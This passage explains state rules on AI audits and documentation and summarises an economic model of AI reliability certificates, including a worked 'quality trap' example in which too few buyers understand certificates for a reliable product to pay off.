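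At the state level, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, too late for anyone choosing a model in December 2026. California has considered two bills on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rules about who may audit AI can help a buyer judge an auditor, but they don't provide audit results.

From January 2027, Colorado will require developers of certain automated decision systems to give the companies that deploy them documentation of known limitations, appropriate use and material updates. These companies will get the information directly, but the developer will still write it.

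### When few buyers understand a certificate

Even if an assessor is honest, up to date and free to publish, the result may have little effect on the market if few buyers understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, models this problem. Two companies each choose whether to sell an ordinary AI product or a more reliable one. The reliable product makes fewer errors, but it is slower and costs more to develop and run. Its seller can buy a certificate, which the model assumes is always truthful.

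Everyone notices the slowness, but only buyers who understand the certificate take the reliability into account. On average, the reliable product's perceived advantage is

Δ = λv − ℓ,

where λ is the share of buyers who understand the certificate, v is the value of the extra reliability and ℓ is the penalty for being slower.

If v = 10 and ℓ = 2, the reliable product is actually better by 8. But if only 10% of buyers understand the certificate, the product's average perceived advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so it looks worse. It looks better on average only if more than ℓ/v, or 20%, of buyers understand the certificate.

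The model also shows why a company might never develop the reliable product. Suppose the reliable product costs 1 more per customer to run, and buyers' attachment to a familiar supplier is worth up to 5. When both companies sell the ordinary product, each makes a profit of 2.5 in the model's units. If one switches to the reliable product and 10% of buyers understand the certificate, it gets 43% of the market and a profit of about 1.9 before development costs. It would do better not to switch, although society would gain about 3, minus the development cost, if it did. If every buyer understood the certificate, the company would earn about 5.4 before development costs, and would switch if those costs were below about 2.9.

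Zhang, Li and Bao call the first situation a "quality trap". They suggest standardised tests and clearer documentation, which would raise λ. They also suggest vendor liability, which works even if buyers understand nothing, because it makes unreliable products more expensive to sell. A regulator could combine the two approaches by reducing liability for vendors that pass an audit.

The model uses no data about real buyers and includes only two companies and one measure of reliability. A bank with specialists to read an evaluation is in a much better position than someone choosing a phone app, so the trap seems more likely in consumer markets. A simple label could help consumers, but a language model has many dispositions, and a single grade could hide the one that matters to a particular customer.

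The hardest assumption to accept is that certificates are truthful, because in the model the vendor buys the certificate. If vendors can choose a lenient assessor, a label that more people understand and trust could lead customers to a worse product. Raising λ therefore helps only if somebody also checks the assessors.
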